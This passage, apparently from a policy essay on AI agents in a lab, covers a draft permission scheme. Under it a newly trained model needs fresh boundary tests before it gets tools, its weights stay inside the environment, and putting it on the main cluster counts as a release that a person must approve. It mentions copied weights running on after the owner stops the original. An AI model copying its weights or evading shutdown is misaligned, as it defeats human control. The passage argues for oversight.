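The larger difficulty is that no one has tested the new model against the boundary. The agent can measure how well the model answers questions, because a model without tools can do little by itself. But under the draft, a new model ends the old permission, so the agent can't give the model tools and let it run programs until the owner has repeated the boundary tests with it. This delay may be unnecessary for a small model that is much weaker than the agent, and the laboratory could reasonably agree in advance to exempt models below a certain size.

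The weights also have to stay in the environment. NIST, NSA and CISA single out copying weights and using a model unmonitored as things to restrict, because a copy elsewhere on the cluster could keep running after the owner had stopped the original. If the new model is good enough to run the next night's experiments on the main cluster, giving it that job is a release, and a person has to decide whether to do it.
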